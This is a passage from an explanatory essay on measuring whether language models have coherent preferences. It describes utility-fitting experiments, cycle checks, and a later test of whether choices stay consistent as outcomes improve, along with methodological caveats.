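Even this measure relies on assumptions about what matters to a model. Contradictory answers might mean only that a model was indifferent, so Graham and colleagues chose questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They acknowledge that their idea of a clear-cut answer largely matches what developers train models to say, which could favour the ordinary models over the altered ones. A model that did not care whether people drive drunk could give both answers without being confused about its goals.

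### Utility functions for language models

Other researchers ask language models about their preferences and try to fit a utility function to the replies. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They required 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

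Since a model doesn't always give the same reply, they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances to match the choices as closely as possible, and a good match suggests that the choices reflect one underlying ranking.

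Larger models' choices fitted better. Mazeika and colleagues also checked for cycles among sets of three outcomes, and found them in fewer than 1% of cases for the largest models. Following Bronars, we can compare this with random choice. If a coin toss decided each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible patterns would be cycles, so random preferences would be cyclic 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

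A forced choice hides indifference and the gaps in preferences that Thornley defends. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time when the question is asked in both orders, which looks the same as having no preference between them. Graham and colleagues describe a related problem with asking models to compare the lives of people from different countries. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to such questions, GPT-4o chose it every time. Without that option, a slight association with a country's name might have decided the answer.

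In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) pose the most serious challenge to the fitted utilities by testing whether the preferences carry over to slightly different outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three better and three worse versions of each. They kept 100 sets of seven, counting the original outcome, after people and another model had checked the results.

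They compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. For every set and every alternative, they then asked whether the model's rate of choosing the outcome ever fell as the outcome improved. A sequence such as 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90% passes, but it fails if the 65% becomes 45%. These are the shares of sequences that passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
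|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model. The middle-sized model did best in both conditions, so these results don't support the idea that preferences become more coherent as models grow. The results are still far from random, since seven rates in random order, with no ties, would rise at every step in only one case out of 5,040.

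A single small dip makes a whole sequence fail the test, even if the model's choices mostly follow the improvements. But a model that always picked the first option would pass every comparison without responding to the outcomes, because it would choose every version exactly half the time and its rates would never fall. Ajayi and colleagues therefore add measures of whether the rates tend to rise.

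Like the test of our shopper, this one assumes that more is better. Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes about films, books and games because more of them isn't always better, and they used GPT-5.5 to check that each version improved on the last. A model with unusual values might fail the test by following a ranking that differs from GPT-5.5's. This seems unlikely to explain most of the failures, because the checks kept only sets whose order was clear. But because of this assumption, the test measures whether a model consistently prefers more of what the researchers think is good.

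The two sets of results are compatible. A model can rank very different outcomes reliably and still make disorderly choices when an outcome changes only a little, much as the coffee drinker could taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three but not between one and two. Ajayi and colleagues' test is the better guide to what the model will do with an option outside the original list, because it uses new options. Even a good score would be little evidence of how the model behaves outside such questions. Graham and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and Ackerman, who found that the preferences a model states do not predict how it behaves on real tasks.
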